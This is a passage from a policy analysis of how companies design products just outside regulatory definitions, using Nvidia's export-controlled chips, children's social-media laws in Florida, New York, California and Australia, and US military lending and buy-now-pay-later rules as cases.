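The H20's score is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is below 3.2, so the fourth row of the table doesn't apply either. Its large area helped, because a chip of 740 square millimetres or less with the same performance would have reached 3.2. Nvidia also kept two smaller chips just under other limits in the definition. The L20 has a density of about 3.1, and the L2 has a score of about 1,540, just under the 1,600 at which density starts to count.

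| Chip | Processing score | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free | Free |

A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100, so the revised rule made training in China more expensive. But when a chip runs a finished model, it has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and this often takes longer than the calculation. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so for a single user it can produce at most about 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens a second, compared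 with 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 for the H100. This makes the H20 about a fifth faster, but it loses the advantage when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them and calculation becomes the bottleneck.

The 2023 definition did not cover memory speed. It also dropped the earlier limit on the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 the 900 GB/s that it had withheld from the H800. These omissions became more important as developers began to rely on models that reason at length before they answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that training such models with reinforcement learning requires generating large numbers of samples quickly. A chip that runs models well therefore also helps to improve them.

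### Evasion or compliance

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary when the H20 appeared, saw such redesigns as attempts to defeat the controls. In December 2023 she warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it enabled China to do AI, she would "control it the very next day".

Nvidia replied that the A800 met a published test, which is a strong legal argument. The government chose 600 GB/s, and a limit means little unless companies may sell products below it. Nvidia had also given up some of the performance that the government singled out as dangerous. Under the three tests for avoision that Yew and colleagues proposed, the A800 kept to the letter of the rule and made more economic sense than complying. The remaining test is whether it went against the rule's intent, which depends on whether officials wanted to keep all fast processors from China or only those that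 worked well in large clusters. The 2022 text supports the narrower aim, but its stated purpose and the 2023 revision support the broader one.

Lam thought it made "ample business sense" for Nvidia to reconfigure a product for such a large market. On that view, companies will design products to fall just below any numerical limit, and officials should choose the number with those products in mind. The H20 supports this, since Nvidia designed it to fall below the limits after the bureau had changed the original one and added a second measure. Even so, the change reduced the processing power of the best data-centre chip that Nvidia could freely sell in China by 85 percent between the H800 and the H20. A vaguer standard, such as "chips useful for advanced AI", would have been harder to design around, but exporters would not have known which shipments were legal.

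### Licences for the H20, then for stronger chips

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. The notice covered what the 2023 definition had left out, without a new public rule. But in July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

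The government relaxed the controls further in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie, certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and take precautions about customers and remote access. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent cap on volume.

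To qualify, a chip must have a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The public test now included memory speed, but the limit was high enough to let much stronger chips through. The H200 qualifies with about the same processing score as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a score of about 20,900. Officials seem to have set the new limits just above an existing product, whereas in 2022 they set the processing limit just below one.

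### Renting chips abroad

The chip limits governed where companies could ship a processor, but people can use a processor remotely from another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one. Renting required no redesign, and it could leave more harm unprevented than the H20 did, because the customer could use the best chips available.

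A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern. The 2023 rule dealt with part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig notes that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance issued in May that this requirement still applied. A Chinese company building its own data centre in Malaysia therefore needed licensed chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

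The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl. The executive branch then issued a rule under its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from circumventing the controls through data centres in third countries.

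Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or in other places such as Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. However, Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay before this data-centre requirement applies. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert chips. This second requirement does not apply to qualifying customers with American headquarters or an American parent.

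For chips above the performance limits, coverage under the new rule also depends on who uses them. If officials treat a particular amount of computing as "significant", a Chinese developer could try to spread its rentals over several data centres and stay below that amount at each. It could also rent through a company whose ultimate parent is outside the listed countries. These loopholes are still theoretical, as the rule is only a few weeks old.

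### Why officials could repair the definition

The government could respond to Nvidia's redesigns more easily than New York City could respond to employers who decide that their hiring software is exempt. Very few companies sell chips this powerful, so officials have only a few product lines to watch. The features are also measurable. Under both rules, the processing score uses the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure, so Nvidia could lower a chip's official score only by telling customers the chip was slower. An employer, by contrast, can privately decide how much weight to give a hiring score.

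The bureau also didn't need a new statute to change its limits, whereas California would need one to change its threshold for frontier models. It issued the 2022 and 2023 changes as interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect before responding to public comments. It received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and responded to them in the 2023 rule that revised it.

Even so, amending the rule to cover Nvidia's redesigned chips took a year. The bureau had rejected a six-month delay of the 2022 rule because Chinese buyers could have used the time to acquire equipment and stockpile components. Those buyers then had about a year to buy the redesigned chips, the A800 and H800. The bureau can also use quick amendments to loosen the limits. Its January 2026 rule, which needed no vote in Congress, made it easier to export chips with the H100's processing power.

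## Social media: laws that list addictive features

Laws that protect children on social media have to distinguish the services they target from email, news sites and online shops. Recent laws in Florida, New York and California do this by function, such as how a service selects or presents posts. Australia's law depends mainly on a service's purpose. With social media, unlike chips, American legislators also have a constitutional reason to list functions. Courts can block a law that is too vague or that singles out speech for its content, and a list of technical features reduces both risks.

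| Law | Structure of the definition | Cheapest way out |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, HB 3 | User content AND heavy use by under-16s AND selection by user data AND (any of five features) | Fall just below the heavy-use threshold |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | User content AND ranking by user data AND a significant part of the service, UNLESS an exception applies | Show minors only accounts they follow |
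| California, SB 976 | Much the same as New York's | Much the same as New York's |
| California, AB 1709 | Infinite scrolling OR algorithmic autoplay OR any feature the attorney general adds | None: each must go for under-16s |
| Australia, minimum-age law | (Social purpose AND interaction AND posting) OR named in the rules, UNLESS excluded | Qualify as a messaging or gaming service |

### Florida's four criteria

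HB 3, enacted in March 2024, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on covered platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. Under Florida Statutes' *Social media use for minors*, the law covers a platform only if it meets four criteria:

- Users can upload content, or view other users' content or activity.
- At least 10 percent of its daily active users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more on it on the days they use it.
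- It uses algorithms that analyse user data to select content.
- It has any one of five "addictive features": infinite scrolling, push notifications about the user's account, counts of likes or shares, autoplay video, or live-streaming.

Services used exclusively for email or direct messaging are exempt. The state can seek up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation.

To avoid the law under the fourth criterion, a company has to remove all five features. Staying below the threshold in the second criterion may be easier. Daily active users are those who used the service on at least 80 percent of days in the past year, or 292 days. Suppose a platform has 200,000 such users under 16, and 20,400 of them, or 10.2 percent, average two hours or more a day. The law applies. If the company cut off 500 of those 20,400 users at 1 hour 55 minutes each day, the share would fall to 9.95 percent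 and the law would no longer apply.

The company could get the same result without reducing anyone's use. If a reward for opening the app every day turned 5,000 occasional users under 16 into daily ones, for a few minutes each, the share would be 20,400 ÷ 205,000, also 9.95 percent. The platform would then no longer meet the definition, because it had gotten more children into a daily habit. This loophole is hypothetical, and using it would take time because the share is based on the previous twelve months.

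A press release from the Florida House of Representatives described a different threshold, under which 10 percent of all daily active users would have to be children who spend at least two hours a day on the platform. On a platform with 10 million daily users, the 20,400 children in the example would be only 0.2 percent. The statute's threshold is therefore much easier to meet than the one in the release.

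A company can also offer children a version that falls outside the definition while keeping the listed features for adults. The district judge who first blocked Florida's HB 3 thought a platform that gave adults the listed features would have to refuse children's accounts, even if those accounts had none of the features. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, rejected that reading in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), saying that a children's version without any of the listed features "would not be covered".

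This lowers the cost of a redesign, because the company can keep its adult product as it is. By the same logic, a children's version that lacked any other required element would be outside the law. For example, a company could keep infinite scrolling and autoplay for children but stop using their data to select posts. That version would leave more of the harm in place, and the court did not discuss it.

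### Feeds that use personal data

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, let minors keep their accounts but bar companies from giving them an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) summarises California's definition as a service, or part of one, that recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of users' media based "in whole or in part" on information associated with the user or the user's device. New York's wording is almost identical. Because of the words "in part", the definition still covers a feed that mixes a little personal data with other signals.

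Both laws have exceptions, including for private messages and posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The simplest lawful feed for a minor is therefore a list of posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, noted that the exception for followed accounts no longer applies if the site also recommends content based on other information about the user.

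Large platforms already know how to build a feed without personal data, because European Union law has required them to offer one since 2023. The main drawback for the companies is that people spend less time on such feeds. Andrew Guess and colleagues measured this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, which randomly assigned consenting adults to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Participants given chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, and about a tenth less on Instagram, than people who kept the usual feeds. Some of the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Teenagers may respond differently, but the experiment suggests that a company would lose revenue by changing the feed and that part of the harm would move to other apps.

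New York's law applies only if addictive feeds are a "significant part" of a service. In September 2025 the attorney general proposed rules that define this as at least 20 percent of the time users spend on the service. If people spend 60 minutes a day on an app and 15 of those on its feed, the feed's share is 25 percent. If the company merged the app with a messaging service that people use for 30 minutes a day, the share would fall to 17 percent, though children would spend as much time on the feed as before. Like the exemptions for chatbots inside other apps, the threshold would favour companies that already own several popular services.

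Until the end of 2026, SB 976 applies only to users whom a company knows to be minors, so a company could avoid its duties without redesigning its product by not finding out users' ages. From 1 January 2027, not knowing will no longer exempt the company, because it must treat every user as a minor unless it has reasonably determined that the user is an adult.

### AB 1709 and Australia's purpose test

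California went further with AB 1709, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Platforms must either stop offering addictive tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or ban those users (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law describes the prohibited features as psychologically exploitative and designed to maximise engagement in ways that foreseeably lead to compulsive use (*Newsom Signs Legislation Banning Addictive Social Media*, 2026). The attorney general can add features by regulation.

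Like New York's Article 48 for chatbots, AB 1709 prohibits each feature separately, so a company that drops autoplay but keeps infinite scrolling still breaks the law. The company could replace it with pages of 20 posts and a "next" button, which would give children a natural place to stop. It could also try pages of 500 posts, which would take a child 83 minutes to scroll through at ten seconds a post. The attorney general could respond to very long pages with a regulation, much as the Commerce Department did with redesigned chips.

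The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto the bill. According to Lecher, the group argued that the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a full ban for under-16s. Newsom said the law was "about the features themselves". Both could turn out to be right, because a law about features can work as a ban. A platform will exclude users under 16 if it would lose more by removing the features than by losing those users.

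Since 10 December 2025, Australia has banned under-16s from holding accounts on covered platforms. The platforms must take reasonable steps to enforce the ban or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law covers a service if enabling social interaction is its sole purpose or a significant one, users can link to or interact with each other, and users can post material. The government can also add or exclude services through rules, and has excluded those whose sole or primary purpose is messaging, gaming, education or health, among others.

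In Australia, a platform could switch off autoplay, infinite scrolling and personalisation and still be covered, because none of these features is part of the definition. A platform that wants to avoid the law would do better to argue about its purpose. The regulator, eSafety, can consider how people use a service as well as how the company describes it, so changing the description should not be enough. But the purpose test also leaves out products with similar features, such as games in which a child can spend hours talking to strangers.

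### A feed that follows the video on screen

Suppose a company builds a short-video app with infinite scrolling and autoplay. The app picks each new clip because it is similar to the one on screen, and it keeps no record of what anyone has watched. A 13-year-old who watches a skateboarding crash gets another crash next, and so does anyone else who watches that clip.

| Law | Deciding question | Likely result |
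|---|---|---|
| HB 3 | Does the app analyse user data to select content? | Outside, if it uses none at all |
| SAFE for Kids Act and SB 976 | Does the feed rely on her previous interactions? | Unclear |
| AB 1709 | Does it offer under-16s infinite scrolling or autoplay? | Covered |

The app doesn't seem to meet HB 3's third criterion because it analyses videos, not users. Florida could reply that the clip on a user's screen is information about what that user is watching. Small conveniences could also make the app meet the criterion. If it selected Spanish clips for phones set to Spanish, it would be using information on users, and HB 3 has no exception for device settings.

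New York and California have an exception for technical information about the device, so the app could use the language setting there. Another exception, which is harder to apply, covers feeds that use information that is not persistently associated with the user and does not concern the user's previous interactions with other people's media. The company must meet both conditions. Deleting the data after every clip meets the first, but the app meets the second only if the clip the user is finishing does not count as a previous interaction by the time the next one starts.

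The company would have a stronger case if its app ignored everything she does. An app that changed the subject because she swiped away after two seconds would be responding to an interaction. An app that ignored her swipes would keep showing her crashes after she had had enough of them, so it would probably hold her attention less well than a personalised feed. But it would still have no natural end. She could watch for three hours, and under HB 3 the company could give her an account without asking her parents.

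AB 1709 covers this app because the law restricts how the app presents videos, regardless of how it chooses them. SB 976 instead restricts how the app chooses videos, so it would allow an endless chronological feed. To comply with both California laws, a company would have to change both the ranking and the scrolling for users under 16.

### Why American legislators list functions

The First Amendment protects social media companies and their users, including children. When a law restricts speech because of its topic or message, courts apply strict scrutiny, which most such laws fail. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, which passes if it serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

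Florida wrote HB 3 with this difference in mind. The Capitolist quoted one of the people behind the bill saying that "we didn't focus on content" because a line about good or bad speech would violate the First Amendment. The approach has worked so far. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce the law during the appeal. The majority held that the definition was likely content neutral because it refers to functions, not types of content. It also noted that HB 3 has no exemptions for news, sports or entertainment. The exemptions in a definition, as well as its elements, can therefore raise constitutional problems.

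The court also counted it in HB 3's favour that platforms could avoid being covered. It saw the law as limited partly because children could still use platforms without the listed features, and because a platform that lost its heavy young users would no longer be covered. A legislature that closed off every way of avoiding coverage might therefore find its law harder to defend, which conflicts with the aim of keeping harmful products within the definition. However, some ways of avoiding coverage are more useful than others in defending the law. Offering a children's version with no addictive features serves Florida's purpose, while attracting light users to lower the share of heavy ones does not.

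Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, calling the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face", CBS News reported. She regarded it as a categorical ban on minors' speech on the covered platforms, and objected that adults would have to identify themselves too. Her argument is strongest for a child whose friends all use one covered platform, because a different platform without them is a poor substitute.

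A panel of the same court ruled for Florida again on 14 October 2026, this time by 3 to 0. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that the panel overturned the injunction and found that the law would probably survive a full challenge. The panel stressed that HB 3 applies only to platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with an addictive feature. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court as adding that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected". The case now returns to the trial court.

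Laws that don't list addictive features may also survive court challenges. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reports that a day later the Eleventh Circuit also lifted an injunction against Georgia's age-verification law, which a district judge had treated as content based.

The Ninth Circuit's September 2025 ruling on SB 976 was more mixed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had argued that "addictive feed" was vague. The court said that a ban on "addictive" algorithms might be vague by itself, but that California had defined "addictive feed" without relying on the word "addictive". The judges said some cases would be close but the criteria were clear. Precise criteria therefore help a definition survive a vagueness challenge, and they also let companies plan around it.

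The judges found that NetChoice had not supplied enough evidence about how different companies' algorithms work. They did not decide that restricting personalised feeds is constitutional. They explained that an algorithm is more likely to be protected speech if it carries out human editorial decisions, and probably is not protected if it responds solely to what users do. A company might therefore add editorial judgment to its feed to strengthen its constitutional case. The feed would still meet the statutory definition, but the state might be unable to enforce the law against it.

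California's SB 976 barred platforms from showing minors how many likes or shares a post had received. The Ninth Circuit held that this ban restricted a message and failed strict scrutiny, because the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The district court had also blocked the law's limits on notifications, and California did not appeal that part of the decision. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling allowed the feed restrictions and the private-account setting to take effect.

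Florida's law includes like counts and notifications in a list of features that help determine which platforms it covers. The Eleventh Circuit treated that list as content-neutral, while the Ninth Circuit treated a ban on one of the listed features as a restriction on content. The two rulings can coexist because the laws differ, but they leave legislators unsure which features they can safely name.

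Terms based on harm have done worse in court. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (March 2026), the Ninth Circuit considered California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which barred businesses from using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. California said the phrase covered acts such as connecting a child with an abuser. The judges accepted that extreme cases were clear but asked whether the phrase also covered lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. A business with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them experienced a harm that an official thought material. The court found that these provisions, and those that relied on the "best interests of children", were likely too vague, and kept them blocked.

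Marmor (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* that the same terms appear in other states' design codes, which may now face similar challenges. AB 1709 could face them too, though no court is known to have ruled on it yet. Infinite scrolling is easy to recognise, but a company may find it hard to know which other designs "foreseeably lead to compulsive use". A court could block that general description and leave the named features in force, which would make the law narrower and easier to design around.

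### What the platforms did

No platform is known to have removed a listed feature to fall outside HB 3, New York's SAFE for Kids Act or SB 976. The companies mainly responded with litigation. Courts blocked HB 3 and SB 976 for long periods, and the SAFE for Kids Act still lacked final rules, so the platforms had little reason to give up features that earn money. Florida sued Snap in April 2025 for allegedly violating HB 3, which suggests that the state did not think Snap had changed Snapchat enough to fall outside the law.

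Australia offers better evidence of companies disputing how a law should classify them. YouTube argued that it was a video platform, not social media. The government at first planned to exempt it, then changed its mind in July 2025. Snap described Snapchat as mainly a messaging app. Both companies disagreed with the regulator but restricted young people's accounts when the law took effect. Services with a better claim to an exclusion, such as WhatsApp for messaging and Roblox for games, were excluded without having to redesign anything.

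Some young Australians turned to apps that had attracted less attention. Lemon8, a photo and video app from TikTok's owner, and Yope, a photo-sharing app, rose in the download charts around the start of the ban, and eSafety asked both companies to assess whether the law covered them. Australia's definition can cover such apps because it applies to any service that fits it, not only those on the regulator's published list, but a small app can gain many users before anyone checks it.

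Children could also keep using some covered services without an account. On YouTube, a signed-out child can still watch videos but loses the parental controls attached to an account. The Eleventh Circuit considered the same gap in HB 3 and found it tolerable, citing Florida's evidence that platforms use account data to make addictive features more effective. That argument is reasonable for a feed built on months of history but weaker for autoplay, which works much the same for signed-out viewers.

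### Whether young people's use fell

In January 2026, weeks after the deadline, the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they believed belonged to under-16s. That is almost two accounts for each of Australia's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The figure came from the platforms' own reports to eSafety.

The count is much weaker evidence of how children spend their time. One child may have lost four accounts, some unused for years, and opened a new one with a false birth date. Another may have lost an Instagram account and moved to a game with a chat function. If 100 children each spent two hours a day on covered platforms before the ban and 30 minutes afterwards, the regulator would record a fall of 150 hours a day. If they also spent an extra hour a day on excluded apps, their total screen time would fall by only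 50 hours a day.

As with Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers, measuring the net effect would require data on children's use of all apps, ideally alongside the same data for similar children elsewhere. Surveys alone are a poor substitute, because a child who has lied to a platform about her age may also lie to an interviewer. Florida would be harder to study than Australia, because HB 3 went through a year and a half of injunctions and stays and its restrictions had no single starting date.

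## Consumer credit: loans and payment apps shaped to fall outside the definition

American rules on lending to soldiers have already gone through a cycle that laws on AI and social media are only beginning. In 2007 the government capped the cost of three narrowly defined kinds of loan, but many soldiers kept borrowing at very high rates through loans just outside the definitions. In 2015 the government adopted a much broader definition, whose effects economists have since studied. Even this definition excludes most plans that split an online purchase into four payments, and it may exclude apps that advance people's wages.

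### Three kinds of loan

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Military Lending Act* (2021) describes how payday lenders in 2006 clustered around military bases and charged 390 to 780 percent a year. At 390 percent, borrowing $100 for two weeks costs $15, and a soldier who can't repay has to borrow again.

Congress passed the Military Lending Act that year. It caps the cost of covered credit at 36 percent a year, including fees and any insurance sold with the loan, and bars lenders from requiring a vehicle title or access to a bank account as security. Congress left the Defense Department to decide which credit the Act covered.

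The Department of Defense's 2007 rule covered payday loans, car title loans (which are secured on the borrower's car), and loans against an expected tax refund. *Limitations on Terms of Consumer Credit Extended to Service Members and Dependents* (2015), which replaced that rule, quotes its definition of a payday loan: closed-end credit of no more than $2,000 for no more than 91 days. Closed-end credit is a fixed sum that the borrower repays on a schedule, whereas open-end credit, such as a credit card, lets the borrower draw and repay repeatedly. The 2007 rule covered car title loans only if they were closed-end and lasted no more than 181 days.

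A payday lender could therefore fall outside the definition by making a loan one day longer or one dollar larger than the definition's maximum, or by offering a credit line. In the cost model, r was close to zero. Complying would have cut the price of a two-week $100 loan from $15 to $1.38.

Each limit on loan size and length gave lenders a way to avoid the definition. Officials had considered loopholes, but the Department of Defense's *Enhancement of Protections on Consumer Credit for Members of the Armed Forces* (2014) explains that they believed the limits, applied together, would leave lenders no room to sell variants. The definition of a refund loan had no such limits, and it still covered those loans in 2014. But some of that business had moved to refund anticipation checks, in which a bank receives the refund, deducts fees and passes on the rest. These checks brought in $550 million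 in fees in 2011, compared with $46 million for refund loans, and it was doubtful whether they were loans.

### Longer, larger and open-ended loans

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, used real cases to argue for a broader rule. CFPB (2014) describes three loans, each of which fell outside the definitions in a different way. The last column of the table shows what each loan would have cost at 36 percent with twelve equal monthly payments.

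| How the loan fell outside the rule | Amount borrowed | Annual rate | Cost of borrowing | Cost at 36 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car title loan with a 12-month term | $2,575 | 300% | $5,720 | About $529 |
| One-year loan of more than $2,000 | $2,600 | 219% | $3,967 | About $534 |
| Credit line from an offshore website | Not given | 584% | Not given | Not known |

A soldier's spouse took out a $2,600 title loan at 300 percent. Twelve payments of about $691 come to $8,295, more than three times the amount borrowed. Because of the longer term, the loan cost the family about $5,190 more than the cap would have allowed, and the lender could also hold the car as security. The loan was outside the payday definition both because of its size and because it ran for longer than 91 days.

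Some banks offered deposit advances, short-term loans that they recovered from the customer's next deposit. They sold these loans as open-end credit. In one year, service members in the CFPB's sample took out more than $50 million in advances and paid about $5 million in fees, at rates that typically exceeded 300 percent. Large banks had begun to drop the product by early 2014, after regulators tightened their guidance.

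The Defense Department's 2013 survey suggests that loans outside the rule were common among enlisted personnel who used high-cost credit. Of those who had taken payday loans, 32 percent said their latest one ran for 91 days or less, 34 percent said it ran for longer, and 23 percent had revolving credit, so at least 57 percent of these loans were outside the rule. Among title loans, only 16 percent clearly met the limit on length. These percentages come from a small group, since only 2 percent of enlisted personnel reported a payday loan and 4 percent a title loan. The department suspected that others hid their loans out of embarrassment.

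It is harder to prove that the 2007 rule caused lenders to change their products. The department was already worried about high-cost instalment loans in 2006, and its 2014 report says that state laws had also pushed payday lenders towards other forms of credit. A survey of 19 online payday lenders found 17 offering terms of more than 91 days and 12 offering more than $2,000, but most such lenders also served civilians. The CFPB's cases are good evidence of harm that remained after the rule, but they are weaker evidence of deliberate redesign than Nvidia's chips because they show single loans rather than the same lender's product before and after the rule. Consumer Federation of America (2012) had already concluded that the rule reduced some abusive lending while equally harmful loans flourished outside it.

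### The 36 percent cap after 2015

In a 2015 rule, the Defense Department replaced its list of problem products with a test from Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, the main federal law on disclosing the cost of credit. Credit for personal, family or household purposes is now covered if it carries a finance charge, such as interest, or if a written agreement lets the borrower repay in more than four instalments. Most lenders had to comply from October 2016 and credit card issuers from October 2017.

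A lender can no longer escape the cap by lengthening a loan, enlarging it or turning it into a credit line. The main exceptions are mortgages and loans secured by the car or other goods they are used to buy. Consumer groups wanted the rule to cover overdraft services and rent-to-own contracts too, but the Truth in Lending test generally excludes fee-based overdraft programmes.

The 36 percent limit applies to interest and other charges combined, which stops a lender from replacing one with the other. Suppose a lender charges 30 percent interest on $1,000, due in one payment after a year, and adds $80 for credit insurance. The loan costs $380, or 38 percent, so the lender can't offer it to a soldier. Card issuers may leave reasonable "bona fide" fees out of the calculation. The department rejected an unconditional exemption for card fees because issuers could have combined a low interest rate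 with high fees.

The department estimated that compliance would cost lenders about $106 million in the first year and $30 million a year after that. It estimated that losing fewer soldiers to debt problems would be worth between $14 million and $133 million a year, so on these figures alone the rule could produce a net loss or a large gain. Finance companies predicted that soldiers would lose access to instalment loans, but the payday lenders' trade association said broader coverage would make consumer protection more consistent. Lenders whose loans the old rule already covered stood to gain if their rivals were covered too.

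### What happened to soldiers' credit

Researchers at the Urban Institute, a think tank, followed borrowers with poor credit scores from 2013 to 2021 and compared areas where most workers were in the military with other areas. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New Study Finds Military Lending Act Expansion Had Limited Impact* (2023), they found no effect on card ownership, credit limits, late payments or debts in collection for these borrowers as a whole. Among those with the lowest scores, people in military areas became 7 percentage points less likely than others to have a credit card and their limits were $1,422 lower, but their late payments did not fall.

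That is a real loss of access for a small group. But the study used data from a major credit bureau, and payday lenders seldom report loans to the major bureaus. The study therefore can't show whether soldiers stopped borrowing at 300 percent, which was the rule's main purpose.

The lenders' behaviour is better evidence on that point. The Defense Department reported in 2021 that several online companies that had charged soldiers up to 700 percent had changed their loans to comply with its rule, with some offering rates up to 35.95 percent. Others stopped lending to soldiers. Financial counsellors and military charities saw fewer people in trouble over high-cost loans, and the department had no indication that soldiers lacked credit. But the department was assessing its own rule, and counsellors may not hear from soldiers whom lenders turn away.

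Economists also disagree about how much payday loans hurt soldiers. An Air Force study that the department cited found that job performance and retention fell where airmen could get payday loans. *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Carter and Skimmyhorn 2017) relied on the Army's nearly random assignment of soldiers to bases, and found that access to the loans had few adverse effects on their credit or careers. The Boston Fed's *The Military Lending Act* reported mixed effects from the original rule. If Carter and Skimmyhorn are right, closing the loopholes prevented less harm to soldiers than one might expect from the 300 percent rates.

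State caps on interest rates may not help the riskiest civilian borrowers. *Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 percent caps in Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota using credit records from nearly four million households. Debt among the riskiest tenth of borrowers fell by about 17 percent compared with similar people in states without caps, but they missed payments just as often. Lenders gave more credit to somewhat safer borrowers. Soldiers may cope better with a cap than these civilians because military relief societies offer them interest-free loans. In 2012 the societies gave $142 million in loans and grants to about 160,000 people.

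### Four payments and no interest

Credit meets the Truth in Lending test if it has either a finance charge or more than four instalments, so a company that wants to avoid the test must offer credit with neither. "Buy now, pay later" companies do this with a plan called "pay in four". For example, a shopper who buys $200 boots pays $50 at the checkout and another $50 every two weeks for six weeks, without interest.

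The store pays the lender instead. If the store gives up 3 percent of a $200 price, the lender earns $6 for lending $150 for an average of four weeks, a return of about 52 percent a year. The shopper pays no finance charge, though the store may raise its prices for all customers to recover the $6.

Federal officials introduced the instalment limit to prevent a similar form of avoidance, in which a seller hides the cost of credit in the price of the goods. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1973 in *Mourning v. Family Publications Service*, a case about magazine subscriptions that customers paid for monthly with no stated interest. But the limit covers only agreements with more than four payments, so pay in four falls just outside it. The limit may not explain the product's design, because the Australian company Afterpay was offering four fortnightly payments at home before it entered the American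 market in 2018, and a short schedule also limits what a lender can lose.

Shoppers lose little by missing the standard disclosures, because the disclosed annual rate would be zero. Late fees are a bigger concern, since a fee for a payment that is actually late doesn't count as a finance charge and so doesn't bring the plan within the definition. An $8 fee on a $50 instalment paid two weeks late is equivalent to an annual rate of about 416 percent.

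Shoppers also lack some credit card users' rights, such as the right to dispute a charge. The CFPB tried to extend those rights in May 2024 with an interpretive rule, a statement of how it read the existing regulation. Regulation Z applies some of its rules to card issuers even when they charge no interest and allow no more than four instalments, and the CFPB argued that certain pay-later accounts worked like cards. Steptoe's *NY DFS Unveils Proposed BNPL Regulations* (2026) notes that the CFPB later withdrew this interpretation. Lenders therefore lost and regained their exemption without changing their products.

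Governor Hochul signed New York's Buy-Now-Pay-Later Act in May 2025. The definition in the draft regulations covers plans whether or not they bear interest, according to Orrick's *New York Proposes Comprehensive BNPL Rule* (2026). Lenders would need a licence. The formal proposal of July 2026 also covers underwriting, disputes and data privacy, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026). Nawrocki (2026), in *New York's BNPL Rules Would Limit Fees Providers Can Charge*, reported that the February draft limited most penalty fees to $8.

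The Act will not protect shoppers until the state adopts final regulations, which is when it takes effect. Quinn (2026) reported in *New York Advances Buy-Now-Pay Later Regulation With Some Significant Changes* that the state was taking comments until 14 September. The Act defines a pay-later loan as closed-end credit for a particular purchase. A company could try to avoid that definition by giving customers a reusable credit line, the same change that took loans outside the military rule of 2007. So far this loophole is only theoretical.

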